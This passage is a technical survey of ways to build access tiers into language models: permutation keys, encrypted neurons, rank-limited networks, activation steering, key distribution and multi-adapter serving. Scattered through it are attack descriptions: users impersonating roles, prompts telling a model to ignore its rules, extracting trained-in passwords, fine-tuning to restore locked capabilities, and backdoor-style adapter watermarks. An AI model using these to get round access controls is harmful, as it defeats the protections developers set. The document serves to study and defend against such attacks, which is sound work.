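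The keyed configuration learned Spanish about as well as an ordinary model did when the researchers fine-tuned the same 5% of its weights, so the swaps themselves do little harm. But this comparison doesn't show whether 5% of the weights would be enough for a more demanding capability, since both models had the same limit.

### What small models and stand-in tasks can show

The experiments show that one checkpoint can hold two working language models and training can add knowledge to one without visibly changing the other. This was far from obvious, given how random swaps affected Qwen. Models with hundreds of millions of parameters are large enough to test this and can still be trained repeatedly with different keys and settings.

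The models El Feghali and colleagues tested are too small to be good at anything dangerous, so they used stand-ins such as Spanish, which is easy to separate from a collection of English web pages. Virology would be harder to separate because it overlaps with ordinary biology. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on virology, but nobody has yet done the same with TLMs.

As with unlocking adapters, a developer would still have to filter the pretraining data. Both configurations learn from the public text, so any virology in it becomes part of the public model, and the key restricts access only to what the developer adds afterwards.

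Scale could help or hurt. El Feghali and colleagues warn that the two configurations may interfere with each other differently in larger models, or leak in new ways. But larger networks may also have more capacity for a second function. When Guo and colleagues trained image classifiers with up to ten keys, ResNet50 consistently lost less accuracy than the smaller ResNet18.

In these experiments, only the keyed configuration had any instruction training, but a public chatbot also has to follow instructions. A commercial developer would have to train the public configuration without degrading the keyed one, and might need to repeat the private fine-tuning whenever the public model changed.

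All of these results come from normal use of the public configuration. El Feghali and colleagues also attacked the released weights in several ways without recovering the private biographies, but they did not prove that the method is secure.

Other research groups do not appear to have published replications or critiques yet. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, September 2026) also puts several levels of access into one set of weights, but it assumes that users can only send queries.

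The researchers themselves have released more models. The McGill-NLP page for *TLM-70M* lists eight TLMs with 20 million to 650 million parameters. Most belong to a series designed to show how the results change with model size. Each model in the series has an ordinary counterpart with the same architecture and amount of training text, used to measure how much the key reduces the public configuration's performance. The smallest, *TLM-20M*, was trained on about 2.2 billion tokens and also has a key covering 5% of its attention heads and neurons. Both models' pages include the key as a file beside the weights, so other researchers can compare the two configurations.

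## Encrypted neurons and adjustable rank in a single file

The developer of a Tiered Language Model has to choose the key before pretraining. Two other designs also put several access tiers in one checkpoint, but they start from a trained model. One encrypts the model's neurons, and the other splits its weight matrices into ordered pieces and lets the provider decide how many to use.

In *SECNEURON*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) consider a developer whose customers run the model on their own computers. The developer encrypts the model once, and every customer downloads the same file. A hospital's key might decrypt the neurons for medical questions but not those for writing code, while a software company's key might do the reverse.

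### Sorting neurons by task

The developer first runs sample texts from each task through the model and records how active each neuron is on average, ignoring the sign. This average is the neuron's importance, I. A neuron that is very active on code may be just as active on everything else, so the score includes a penalty:

S(t, n) = I(t, n) − λ × max I(t′, n)

Here t is the task, n is the neuron, and the maximum covers all other tasks. Suppose λ, the size of the penalty, is 1. A neuron with an importance of 0.9 for code and 0.2 for health scores 0.7 for code. If its importance for health were 0.8, it would score only 0.1.

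For each task, the developer selects the highest-scoring neurons until their scores add up to a chosen share of the total. Wang and colleagues found that about 15% of the neurons were enough to control a task. Some neurons are selected for several tasks, so the developer divides all the neurons into non-overlapping groups and gives each group its own random key.

### Attribute-based encryption

The developer now needs a way to give each customer the right keys. Attribute-based encryption encrypts a message for anyone who fits a description, rather than for a particular recipient as ordinary encryption does. *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption* (Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters, 2007) introduced the version that SecNeuron uses. In the paper's example, an FBI agent encrypts a memo for staff of the public corruption office who work in Knoxville or San Francisco, for senior managers, and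 for one named consultant, without needing to know who all these people are.

An authority creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and a master key, which it keeps. It uses the master key to make a private key for each user, based on that user's attributes. The sender attaches a policy to the encrypted message, and a private key opens the message only if its attributes satisfy the policy. No server has to check permissions, so the encrypted message can be stored safely on an untrusted computer.

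The policy is a tree of ANDs and ORs. To encrypt a message, the program picks a secret number and passes it down the tree. At an OR, every branch gets the same number. At an AND with two branches, the program draws a random straight line whose height at 0 is the secret, and gives the branches the heights at 1 and 2. If the secret is 7 and the line is 7 + 3x, the branches get 10 and 13. Someone with both can recover the secret by computing 2 × 10 − 13 = 7, but either number alone is compatible with any secret. The real scheme does this arithmetic inside the exponents of very large numbers, so users never see the branch numbers.

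Two users can't combine their attributes. An agent in San Francisco's terrorism office and a friend in New York's public corruption office have the right city and the right office between them, but they can't open the memo. The authority mixes a different random number into each private key, so parts of two keys can't be used together to decrypt it.

### A customer with code but not health

Attribute-based encryption would be too slow for millions of neurons. SecNeuron encrypts the weights with AES, a fast standard cipher, and uses attribute-based encryption only to lock the AES keys. With two tasks, a software company that has permission for code but not health can open three of the four groups:

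| Neurons selected for | Permission needed | Can the company open them? |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | Code | Yes |
| Health only | Health | No |
| Both tasks | Code or health | Yes |
| Neither task | Any | Yes |

The rule for shared neurons keeps the company's code model working well, but it also gives the company some neurons that help with health questions. The penalty in the score is meant to keep this overlap small. Five tasks can produce up to 32 groups, one for each combination of tasks and one for neurons not selected for any task.

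The company downloads the file and asks the developer for a private key. Its software uses this key to unlock three AES keys, then tries them on each neuron. A wrong key produces random bytes, which are easy to recognise. Weights stored as decimals come out impossibly large, and weights stored as small whole numbers are spread evenly over all possible values, unlike those of a trained model. Checking for these patterns identified every undecrypted neuron in the models Wang and colleagues tried. The software then deletes the health neurons, because their random weights would damage the rest of the model.

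For a model with 6.7 billion parameters and five tasks, encryption took 137 seconds and added 8.9 kilobytes to a 6.4-gigabyte file. Decryption took 167 seconds, or 45 seconds with an extra 513-kilobyte list showing which key each neuron needs. If the company later buys access to health, the developer can make a new private key in 6 milliseconds and send it in 694 bytes. The company then uses the key to decrypt the file it already has.

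The *CryptoTensors* file format (2025) uses a similar two-layer scheme. Each tensor, typically a whole table of weights, has its own key, and a master key with access policies protects those keys. A developer can therefore control in detail who can open which part of the file, but encrypting whole tables does not by itself separate a model's knowledge of code from its knowledge of health.

### What the partly locked models could still do

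Wang and colleagues measured accuracy as the percentage of tokens that the model predicted correctly. These are some of their results, with locked tasks in italics:

| Model and locked tasks | Health | Email | Code | Mathematics | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7b, none | 47.2 | 60.7 | 71.7 | 65.8 | 55.9 |
| OPT-6.7b, health | *25.7* | 60.6 | 71.4 | 65.5 | 55.4 |
| OPT-6.7b, email and code | 46.3 | *28.9* | *25.0* | 62.1 | 55.3 |
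| Gemma-2-27b, none | 54.0 | 63.0 | 82.0 | 86.4 | 60.1 |
| Gemma-2-27b, health and code | *27.8* | 60.0 | *50.8* | 85.0 | 59.4 |
| Gemma-2-27b, health, email and code | *21.6* | *29.4* | *36.7* | 82.7 | 56.0 |

The lock on health works well in OPT and barely affects the other tasks. However, many results in the researchers' table are worse than their headline figures, which are accuracy under 25% on locked tasks and a loss of less than 2% on permitted ones. Gemma still predicted half the code tokens correctly in one test with code locked, and accuracy on some permitted tasks fell by about 4 percentage points. Without any key, accuracy was zero on every task.

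Token accuracy is also hard to translate into usefulness, because many tokens are easy to guess from the preceding ones. With the code task locked, Gemma could no longer write meaningful code in response to a prompt that might be used to make ransomware, even though its accuracy on code was still above 35%. On a dataset of malicious code, locking the task reduced accuracy from 59% to 15%.

The researchers also tested whether the locked model leaked its training data. They gave OPT permission for stories but not emails and tried to extract personal details from the Enron emails. The success rate fell from about 30% to below 5%. In a similar test with scientific papers, a membership inference attack did no better than guessing.

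The tasks in these experiments are very different from one another. Wang and colleagues advise against separating very similar tasks, such as writing Python and writing Java, and virology may be just as hard to separate from ordinary biology. Locking a task is also effective only if the task has enough neurons of its own. If every task needed 15% of the neurons with no overlap, a model would have room for only six tasks.

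### From ciphertext to ordinary weights

Wang and colleagues prove that anyone who breaks SecNeuron's encryption must also be able to break AES or the attribute-based scheme. Guessing a 128-bit AES key would mean searching 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possibilities. The proof assumes that the software uses AES correctly, but the published algorithm leaves some doubt about this. The algorithm uses AES to produce a stream of random-looking bits from a key and a counter, then combines the stream with the weights. Reusing any part of the stream would leak information. The algorithm starts each neuron's counter at the neuron's number and doesn't show a separate random value for each neuron. Without one, neighbouring neurons in a group would get overlapping streams.

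Even with perfect encryption, an adversary doesn't need the original health neurons if fine-tuning the rest of the model can restore the health capability. Wang and colleagues don't report testing this, so their results don't show how hard it would be.

Once the software company has decrypted its part of the model, it has ordinary weights that it can copy, fine-tune or pass on, and changing its permissions later won't erase its copies. If it shares them with a hospital that has decrypted the health neurons, the two can rebuild the whole model together. The protection against combining private keys doesn't prevent this, because each customer has decrypted only what it was allowed to. Wang and colleagues leave this problem to the developer's access policy or to a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can hide keys and decrypted weights from the computer's owner.

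### Using part of a weight matrix

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, leave the weights unencrypted and limit how much of them the model uses for each request. They borrow the principle of least privilege from computer security, which is to give every program or user only the access needed for the job. Their Nested Least-Privilege Networks replace a weight matrix W with a product BA. LoRA uses a product of the same form, but adds it to the original matrix. At privilege level g, the network uses only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A:

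W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Each b is a column of B and each a is the matching row of A. For example, let b₁ = (2, 1), a₁ = (1, 1), b₂ = (1, −1) and a₂ = (1, −1), and let the input be (1, 2). Multiplying the input by a₁ gives 1 + 2 = 3, so the first component contributes 3 × (2, 1) = (6, 3). Multiplying it by a₂ gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the second contributes (−1, 1). The output is (6, 3) at g = 1 and (5, 4) at g = 2.

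At g = 1, the first output number is always twice the second, so this matrix cannot produce (5, 4) from any input. Raising g adds possible outputs without taking any away. This is what Rauba and colleagues mean when they say that a lower privilege level shrinks what the model can compute, whereas an output filter only blocks some results.

The researchers first split a trained model's matrices with singular value decomposition, which puts the components with the largest effect first. Dropping the later components without further training ruined the model's predictions, so they fine-tuned B and A. In every training step, they ran the model at full rank and at one random lower rank, and reduced both losses. After this, perplexity stayed close to its full-rank value until the rank was very low.

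### Choosing a level for each request

For each request, a monitor collects information, an allocator uses it to choose the limit g, and an enforcer applies g inside the model. The information could include the user's role or the risk of the request, but the experiments used only the prompt and the model's uncertainty about its answer.

In the most gradual method, the model first answers at the lowest rank. Its uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of its most likely answer. If this is above a chosen threshold, the model tries again at the next rank, up to the maximum. In one test, the model had to decide whether a string of letters contained a shorter string. The small model Qwen2.5-0.5B was almost always right at its full rank of 896 and right 78% of the time at rank 56. The gradual method reached 90% with an average rank of 178, but it had to run the model several times on difficult questions.

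This method sets the rank according to the difficulty of the request, so it does not control access. A member of the public who asked a hard virology question would get more of the model. To create access tiers, the provider would have to check the user's account and set a maximum g. Rauba and colleagues' design allows for such limits, but none of the five allocation methods they tested used one.

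### How much capability a lower rank removes

The researchers trained three small models on three simple tasks and compared their accuracy at full rank and at one-sixteenth of it:

| Model | Matching brackets | Comparing lengths | Finding a substring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99% → 92% | 99% → 71% | 100% → 78% |
| Pythia-1B | 99% → 87% | 99% → 96% | 100% → 76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% → 98% | 100% → 96% | 100% → 97% |

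Performance fell most on harder examples, but Llama hardly got worse at anything. A low rank across the whole model is therefore an unreliable way to restrict a capability, and there is no reason for dangerous knowledge to be in the last components.

Rauba and colleagues got more specific results by lowering the rank of selected matrices in the feed-forward blocks. An automated search chose the settings, rewarding low accuracy on the subjects to be restricted and penalising any loss of more than one percentage point on the others. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it found settings that suppressed chemistry, or chemistry and biology together, with little effect on computer science, mathematics and physics. This selectivity is closer to what access control needs, though the search may partly fit the questions used to guide it. The model is also very small and has much less chemistry to suppress than a modern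 chatbot.

Another experiment tested whether a low rank removes a capability or only hides it. The researchers told Pythia-1B to refuse bracket questions and write a poem about the moon. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the correct answer from the model's last-layer activations. At ranks of 512 and above, the probe could usually find the answer even though the model refused to give it. At ranks of 64 and below, both the probe and the model did little better than guessing.

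This is good evidence that the low-rank model was no longer computing the answer. That matters because an attacker can ask the same question many times. If a model has a 0.1% chance of giving a forbidden answer, the chance of getting it at least once in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Rauba and colleagues argue that repeated attempts can't bring back a computation that the rank limit has removed, but they acknowledge that clever prompting or fine-tuning may recover suppressed capabilities.

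The probe tested the model with the limit on, but the checkpoint still contains the components it disables. Anyone with the complete B and A can set g to its maximum and restore the full model without training. As El Feghali and colleagues point out, the method therefore gives no protection once the weights are released. A provider could publish only the first g components, but would then be withholding part of the model, just as if it had withheld an expert module.

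### Steering activations on a trusted server

Some methods leave the weights unchanged and adjust the activations for each user. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes one called AAAC. The developer computes an average activation, or anchor, for each permission from a small set of labelled questions. If a new question's activations are close to the anchor for the user's permission, the model answers normally. If they are very far away, it refuses. If the distance is in between, the server pushes the activations towards the permitted anchor and away from the others. Against AAAC, attacks in which users pretended to have another role succeeded 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 28% to 31% when the system prompt contained the access rules. Responses took 10% to 25% longer than with no access control.

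In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small adjustment for each permission and applied it along a few directions in the model's hidden state. They tested it on medical-system records included in the prompt, from which the model was supposed to reveal only the details the user was allowed to see. With Llama 3.1 8B, restricted information leaked in 97% of responses without access control, 9% with rules in the system prompt, and none with the better version of PERMIT. When attackers told the model to ignore its rules, leakage with PERMIT rose to 1%.

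Both methods need a server that knows the user's permissions and applies the right adjustment. AAAC's threat model assumes that no one tampers with the system, and Sun and colleagues offer no formal security guarantee. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the adjustment out.

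## Storage and distribution of keys

A method like PERMIT runs on a trusted server, so the developer doesn't have to send users any secrets. Authorised users who run the model on their own computers need a secret, such as a password, a file of weights or a list of swaps. A small secret is easy to send, but users can also easily share it with others.

### Published sizes

El Feghali and colleagues compare the permutation key of a Tiered Language Model (TLM) with a LoRA adapter that does the same job. In their 180-million-parameter model, an adapter with 1% as many weights as the model learned Spanish about as well as a key covering 5% of the weights. They used these percentages to calculate sizes for other models:

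| Model parameters | LoRA adapter | Permutation key | Adapter size ÷ key size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 3 MiB | 5.85 KiB | 560 |
| 650 million | 11 MiB | 12.71 KiB | 859 |
| 1 billion | 16 MiB | 16.70 KiB | 995 |
| 100 billion | 1.9 GiB | 265.58 KiB | 7,378 |
| 200 billion | 3.7 GiB | 539.06 KiB | 7,140 |

A KiB is 1,024 bytes, a MiB is 1,024 KiB and a GiB is 1,024 MiB. The largest TLM the researchers trained has 650 million parameters, so the last three rows are projections. These projections assume that a 1% adapter would still match a 5% key in a much larger model, or for a harder capability than Spanish.

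The ratio of adapter size to key size is higher for the largest models because each of their neurons has more weights. Doubling a network's width doubles both the number of neurons in each layer and the number of weights in each neuron, so the layer has four times as many weights. An adapter that is always 1% of the model therefore becomes four times as large, while the key roughly doubles because it only lists neurons.

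Expert modules are much larger than prompt keys or cryptographic keys. Each GRAM module in Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter models has about 49 million weights, or 98 MB at two bytes per weight. Each expert that a data owner adds to the largest FlexOlmo model has roughly 4.3 billion weights, or 8.6 GB. A ten-token SUDO key contains about 150 bits of information, which fit in 19 bytes. In Wang and colleagues' SecNeuron, each customer needs a 694-byte private key but must first download the encrypted model.

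### How long a permutation key has to be

The key sizes in the table are theoretical minimums. The released keys are larger because they are text files containing every swap. In principle, the developer and the user could agree on a numbered list of all M possible keys, and the developer could then send only the key's number, which takes log₂ M bits.

To count the keys, suppose a model has N blocks of one kind and the key makes k swaps. The developer first chooses the 2k blocks that will move, then divides them into pairs. The first block has 2k − 1 possible partners, the next unpaired block has 2k − 3, and so on. Multiplying the number of choices by the number of pairings gives:

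M(N,k) = N! / ( (N − 2k)! 2ᵏ k! )

For example, with six neurons and two swaps, there are 15 ways to choose four neurons and 3 ways to pair them. That makes 45 keys, and log₂ 45 is about 5.5, so six bits are enough.

For a realistic case, take the 180-million-parameter TLM, which has 12 layers according to McGill-NLP. Its total size fits a hidden state of 768 numbers, with 6,144 neurons and 12 attention heads in each layer. That would give it 73,728 neurons and 144 heads. El Feghali and colleagues use about three quarters of the moved weights for neurons and the rest for heads, so a 5% key should have about 2,219 neuron swaps and 5 head swaps:

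log₂ M(73,728, 2,219) + log₂ M(144, 5) ≈ 47,875 + 59 = 47,934 bits

This is 5,992 bytes, or 5.85 KiB, which matches the published figure.

However, the researchers' table of loading times lists only 878 neuron swaps and 2 head swaps for this model, which would take about 2.5 KiB and move only about 2% of the weights. A 5.85 KiB key with that many swaps would use about 55 bits per swap, but identifying two of the 73,728 neurons takes only about 32. The key they timed was therefore probably smaller than the 5% key in their size comparison. The 2,742 neuron swaps listed for the 650-million-parameter model also look too few.

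### Does the small size matter?

A 100-billion-parameter checkpoint takes up about 200 GB at two bytes per weight. A 1.9 GiB adapter adds about 1% to that, so anyone who can download the checkpoint can also download the adapter. El Feghali and colleagues, however, count the key's size among its main advantages and argue that sending adapters securely becomes impractical as models grow and the number of tiers increases.

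The developer doesn't have to send the adapter secretly either, and could instead encrypt it with AES and publish the encrypted file beside the checkpoint. Authorised users would then need only the AES key, which is 32 bytes long in the strongest version of the cipher. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the permutation key in the table would be about 8,500 times as large. This scheme is an inference from standard cryptography, not an experimental result, though SecNeuron already distributes encrypted neurons in much the same way.

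A developer could shorten a permutation key to the same length. Before pretraining, the developer would choose 32 random bytes as a seed and use a cryptographic random number generator to turn them into a list of swaps. A user with the seed and the same generator would get the same list. This would limit the developer to 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, which is far too many for anyone to try. El Feghali and colleagues did not test this, but they already choose their swaps at random, so a good generator should work just as well.

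Both secrets would then be 32 bytes, whatever the size of the model. A much shorter secret could be unsafe. Wang and colleagues base their security estimate for SecNeuron on 128-bit AES keys, but their algorithm, as written, generates 64-bit keys. This may be a mistake, since AES doesn't support 64-bit keys. If the keys contained only 64 random bits, a thousand processors each testing a billion keys per second could try them all in about seven months.

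Openness is a better argument for permutation keys. El Feghali and colleagues object that withholding adapters prevents outside researchers from studying them, and encrypting them would have the same effect. Anyone can examine all the weights of a TLM, though without the key they can't see how the private configuration arranges them. The disadvantage is that a leaked permutation is much harder to replace than a leaked AES key.

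### Passwords and hosted adapters

Security engineers normally plan to replace keys. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers how long to use a key, how to change or revoke it, and how to recover after a compromise. According to NIST, the previous edition discusses keeping an inventory of keys. For a language model, the inventory would list who holds which credential.

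A password trained into the model is easy to send, but everyone in a tier shares it, as with the SUDO key. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan) argues that a developer would have to repeat fine-tuning for each new client and feature, and that attackers can extract passwords from the weights.

If the password leaks, the provider of a hosted model can immediately block every prompt that contains it, but this also locks out authorised users until the provider has retrained the model with a new password. The provider can learn from the server logs only which accounts used the leaked password. If the checkpoint is public, existing copies will keep accepting the leaked password.

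Adapters are easier to manage when they stay on the provider's server. In He, Duddu and Asokan's design, the server keeps a profile of the features each customer has bought. The provider can revoke access by editing the profile, without retraining anything or sending a file. If a customer shares a login, the provider can identify the account from the logs.

### Marking downloaded adapters

The developer can't take back an adapter that a customer has downloaded. Re-encrypting it with a new key protects only future downloads. A new base model may not work with the old adapter, but the customer can keep the old base model too. The developer can stop sending updates, which may help if the adapter contains prices or news, but not if it contains patient records.

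The developer can still try to find out where a leaked copy came from. *LoRAGuard* (2025) describes a hidden watermark, in which the owner trains an adapter to give a particular output for each of several unusual inputs. To check whether another company's chatbot uses the adapter, the owner sends the chatbot these inputs and looks for the expected outputs. The watermark is a backdoor, like the password in a password-locked model, but it identifies the adapter instead of unlocking a capability.

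Some people subtract an adapter from a base model instead of adding it, which can erase an ordinary watermark. LoRAGuard therefore trains two marks together:

L = L_yang(base + adapter) + L_yin(base − adapter)

The first loss teaches the marked responses for normal use, and the second teaches another set that appears when someone subtracts the adapter.

In related work on image generators, *AuthenLoRA* (2025) trains an adapter to learn a visual style and an invisible watermark together, so that every image made with it should carry the watermark. It also includes a training step to reduce false positives, which matter if the developer might cut off a customer because of a match. *LoRA-Key* (2026) avoids repeating this training for every adapter by using one watermark adapter that an owner can combine with many others. Neither paper shows that its method would work on text.

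A mark that identifies the owner doesn't show which customer leaked the adapter, because every customer's copy has the same mark. The developer would need to mark each copy differently. It could add a tiny amount, +ε or −ε, to each weight in a random pattern unique to the customer. To trace a leak, the developer would subtract the original adapter from the leaked one. Then, for each customer, it would multiply the differences by that customer's pattern and add up the results.

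For an adapter with n weights, the total would be nε² for the customer who leaked it and typically about √n ε² for anyone else, because the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. A 16 MiB adapter has about 8.4 million weights, so the leaker's total would be roughly 2,900 times as large as anyone else's. This assumes the customer leaks the file unchanged. Fine-tuning it, or replacing B and A with another pair that has the same product, could hide the pattern. The developer would also have to send every customer a different file, so it couldn't publish one encrypted adapter for everyone.

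### Permutations shared by a tier

All users in a tier of a TLM need swaps that produce the same arrangement, because the model was trained with only that arrangement. The developer therefore can't revoke one user's key without replacing the key for everyone in the tier.

In principle, the developer could still give each user a slightly different list. The order of neurons within a layer doesn't matter, so several lists can produce the same model. Suppose a key moves neurons A and B from layer 1 to layer 2, and C and D the other way. Swapping A with C and B with D produces the same model as swapping A with D and B with C. Ten independent choices like this give 1,024 different lists, enough to identify each of 1,000 users. But a user who understood this could shuffle the pairings before leaking the list, so that it no longer identified them.

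Once a checkpoint is public, changing the order of the neurons within each layer is not enough to replace a leaked key. The reordered model would work exactly as before, and the old key would list the wrong neurons for it. But the leaked key still works on the old file, and an attacker could match the neurons in the two files by comparing their weights.

After a leak, the developer has to pretrain another model with a new key and repeat the private fine-tuning. El Feghali and colleagues took about 12 hours to pretrain their smaller TLM on eight H100 processors, and 16 hours for the version with three keys. Doing this after every leak would be extremely expensive for the largest commercial models. Even then, the new key would protect only what the developer added to the new model, because the leaked key would still unlock the old one.

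### Attribute-based keys

SecNeuron gives each customer a different private key, which should make leaks easier to trace. If a customer posts the key online, the developer can check it against a record of issued keys. But Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters's encryption scheme lets a customer use fresh random numbers to make a new key with the same attributes, and this new key would not match the record. The customer could also share the AES keys that the private key unlocks. Every customer with the same permission gets the same AES keys, so they don't identify who leaked them.

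Wang and colleagues present removing a permission as no harder than adding one, giving the example of a device that switches to a child mode through a key exchange. This works only if the device deletes the old key and the weights it has already decrypted. A customer who controls the software can keep both, unless the key and weights are inside a trusted execution environment. The researchers add that such an environment could stop customers from collecting permissions one by one until they have the complete model.

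To exclude a customer from future releases, the developer could add a requirement such as "licensed for 2027" to the access policy and send new private keys to everyone else. Encrypting the next version would take a few minutes for a model the size of the one Wang and colleagues tested. The excluded customer could still open the old version.

### Three tiers and 1,000 users

Suppose a developer has a model with 1 billion parameters, which takes up about 2 GB. Of its 1,000 users, 700 have public access, 250 are in a middle tier and 50 are in a top tier that includes everything in the middle one. Each restricted tier has its own adapter or permutation key, so a user in the top tier needs two. If each adapter is 16 MiB, the users' adapters total 250 × 16 MiB + 50 × 32 MiB, or about 5.5 GiB.

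One user in the middle tier then posts their credential, adapter or key online:

| Design | Total sent to users, apart from the model | What the developer has to do after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Password in the prompt | 300 short strings | Fine-tune the model and send 250 new passwords |
| Adapters on the server | Nothing | Reset or close one account |
| Downloaded adapters | 5.5 GiB | Trace the copy if it has a mark, and stop sending that user updates |
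| Permutation keys | 5.7 MiB | Pretrain a new model, send it to all 1,000 users, and send new keys to 300 |
| Attribute-based keys | 0.7 MB | Encrypt the model again, send it to all 1,000 users, and issue new private keys |

The total for attribute-based keys is based on 694 bytes per user and includes the public tier, because SecNeuron encrypts even the neurons that every authorised user may open. With encrypted adapters or permutation seeds, the secrets would total only 11.2 kB, but 300 people would still share the same secret for the middle tier.

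If each of those 300 people has a 1% chance of leaking the key in a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the developer can't trace the leak, it has to send the replacement key to all 300 people, including the one who leaked the original.

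## Serving several access tiers from one system

A provider that hosts the model has fewer secrets to distribute, but its hardware has to run every tier for many users at once. How much hardware it needs depends mostly on whether users in different tiers can share the same weights.

### Why shared weights are cheap

A language model answers in two stages. In the prefill stage, it processes the whole prompt at once. In the decode stage, it generates one token at a time, and each token needs another pass through all the layers. For every earlier token, the attention blocks use two lists of numbers called a key and a value (this key is unrelated to access keys). The server stores these lists in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

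At each decoding step, the GPU (the type of processor that runs most language models) reads all the model's weights from its memory. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at two bytes per weight. An Nvidia A100 reads about 2,000 GB per second, so reading the weights takes about 7 milliseconds. The arithmetic for a single token takes far less time, so a GPU with one user spends most of each step waiting for data. If the server combines 32 requests into a batch, the GPU reads each weight once and uses it for 32 tokens.

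*Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) found that increasing the batch from 1 request to 32 lengthened a decoding step from 11 ms to only 13 ms for short texts, so the GPU produced about 27 times as many tokens per second. For longer texts, the step went from 17 ms to 34 ms, and tokens per second rose only 16-fold, because the GPU also has to read each request's own KV cache, which grows with the text.

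*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar gain on an H100, where a batch of 32 raised the output of Qwen3-8B from 24 to 654 tokens per second. With vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, the same model reached 13,393 tokens per second. The improvement comes partly from faster code and partly from vLLM letting new requests join the batch as others finish.

Suppose 30 public users and 2 restricted-tier users are waiting for answers. If all 32 requests can share a batch, each step takes about 13 ms, based on Chen and colleagues' figures for short texts. If the restricted tier has its own model on the same GPU, the server has to run the two models in turn, so each round takes about 24 ms and everyone's text appears at roughly half the speed. The second model also takes up memory the server could have used for KV caches. Giving the restricted tier its own GPU avoids the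 delay but leaves an expensive processor nearly idle.

With prompt credentials, a server can process all users in one batch because they all run the same weights. A ten-token SUDO key adds ten tokens to the prefill stage and ten entries to the KV cache, and the server needs no new software. Saha and colleagues' sudoLLM requires more computation because a second model rewrites every question.

### Batching requests that use different adapters

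The usual way to run a single LoRA adapter is to add its correction to the weights in advance. The model then runs as fast as before, but it suits only the users of that adapter. To serve several adapters together, the server leaves the weights alone and calculates the correction separately:

W′x = Wx + B(Ax)

Here x is a token's list of activations. The server computes Wx for the whole batch at once, then adds B(Ax) using each user's adapter. With a rank-16 adapter, B(Ax) can take less than 1% as many multiplications as Wx, so nearly all the computation is shared. For a public user who needs no adapter, the server skips B(Ax).

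The second part is small, but a GPU handles it inefficiently because it works best on one large multiplication. Chen and colleagues wrote a GPU program, or kernel, that places requests for the same adapter next to each other and processes all the groups in one operation. It multiplies each list of activations by A to shrink it, then by B to expand it. They found that a batch using many adapters ran at nearly the same speed as a batch using one.

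Punica keeps the base model on the GPU and fetches adapters as requests arrive. Copying an adapter from main memory took about 2 ms, while a decoding step took about 30 ms. The GPU can therefore continue its current batch during the copy, and the new request joins at the next step. Punica also sends each new request to the busiest GPU that still has room, which keeps batches large and frees other GPUs.

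*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) addresses the gaps, sometimes too small to use, that can form as adapters and KV caches of different sizes enter and leave GPU memory. It divides the memory into equal pages, each holding one vector as long as the model's hidden state. The keys for 16 tokens in one layer fill 16 pages, and so does one of the two matrices in a rank-16 adapter. Both can use any free pages, even scattered ones. S-LoRA also uses the queue to identify and fetch the adapters that the next batch will need.

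In 2023, Punica produced 12 times as many tokens as other serving systems and added 2 ms per token. That year, S-LoRA served thousands of adapters from one GPU, with up to four times the throughput of vLLM, which then had only basic support for adapters.

### What current systems support

Mainstream serving software has since adopted these methods. In vLLM, requests with different adapters can share a batch in both stages, up to a limit that the operator sets, according to a thread on its forum (*Does vLLM support concurrent decoding with multiple LoRA adapters in online inference?*). SGLang, a competing program, credits S-LoRA and Punica in its documentation (*LoRA Serving*) and has a default limit of eight adapters per batch. vLLM (2026) extended its support to mixture-of-experts models. This required a new kernel because each token's correction depends on both the adapter and the experts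 that the router picks.

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports a small test that comes closest to a system with a few access tiers. The test ran Qwen3-8B with three adapters in vLLM on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. Output rose from 889 to 1,683 tokens per second as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 16 to 64. The paper concludes that switching between adapters did not slow the system much.

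*EpiLoRA* (2026) presents a faster way to run adapters, but its advantage over vLLM depends on the test. With 32 adapters, it beat vLLM's best settings by only 5% to 9% on most combinations of model and GPU. The gap was clearer with a single request on an H100, where the adapter added 1.9 ms of GPU time per token in vLLM and 0.4 ms in EpiLoRA. Even then, EpiLoRA was 9% to 14% slower than using no adapter.

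*LoRazor* (2026) shows a much larger slowdown. With 128 adapters on a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, vLLM peaked at about 51 requests per second. S-LoRA was once faster than vLLM, but an adapted version of it peaked at about 39 in this test. LoRazor, which trims the adapters' work, handled 125 requests per second. *LoRAForge* (2026) compresses adapters and processed about 1.5 times as many tokens per second as vLLM's own adapter code. Speed tests do not measure whether blocking adapters still refuse reliably after trimming or compression, so a developer should check that separately.

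Large companies can also move the adapters to separate hardware. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) usually puts them on eight dedicated GPUs. It handled about three times as many requests as S-LoRA while meeting the same response-time targets.

Most developers who want access tiers need far fewer than 128 adapters. With three tiers, every adapter can stay in GPU memory, so S-LoRA's paging hardly matters. The larger tests are more relevant to designs like Jayaraman and colleagues' Union, which trains a separate adapter for each combination of permissions.

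### Adapters attached for a whole session

He, Duddu and Asokan's *Locket* attaches adapters at login to block the features locked for that customer. On an A100, attaching an adapter took about 1 second and detaching it took 0.02 seconds. The time to the first token was about 3 ms regardless of how many adapters were attached.

These measurements don't cover customers sharing a GPU. *Locket* adds the combined correction to the model's weights for the whole session, so a customer who has bought access to mathematics can't share a batch with one who hasn't. A one-second delay at login is acceptable, but a server that changed adapters between requests would spend much of its time attaching them.

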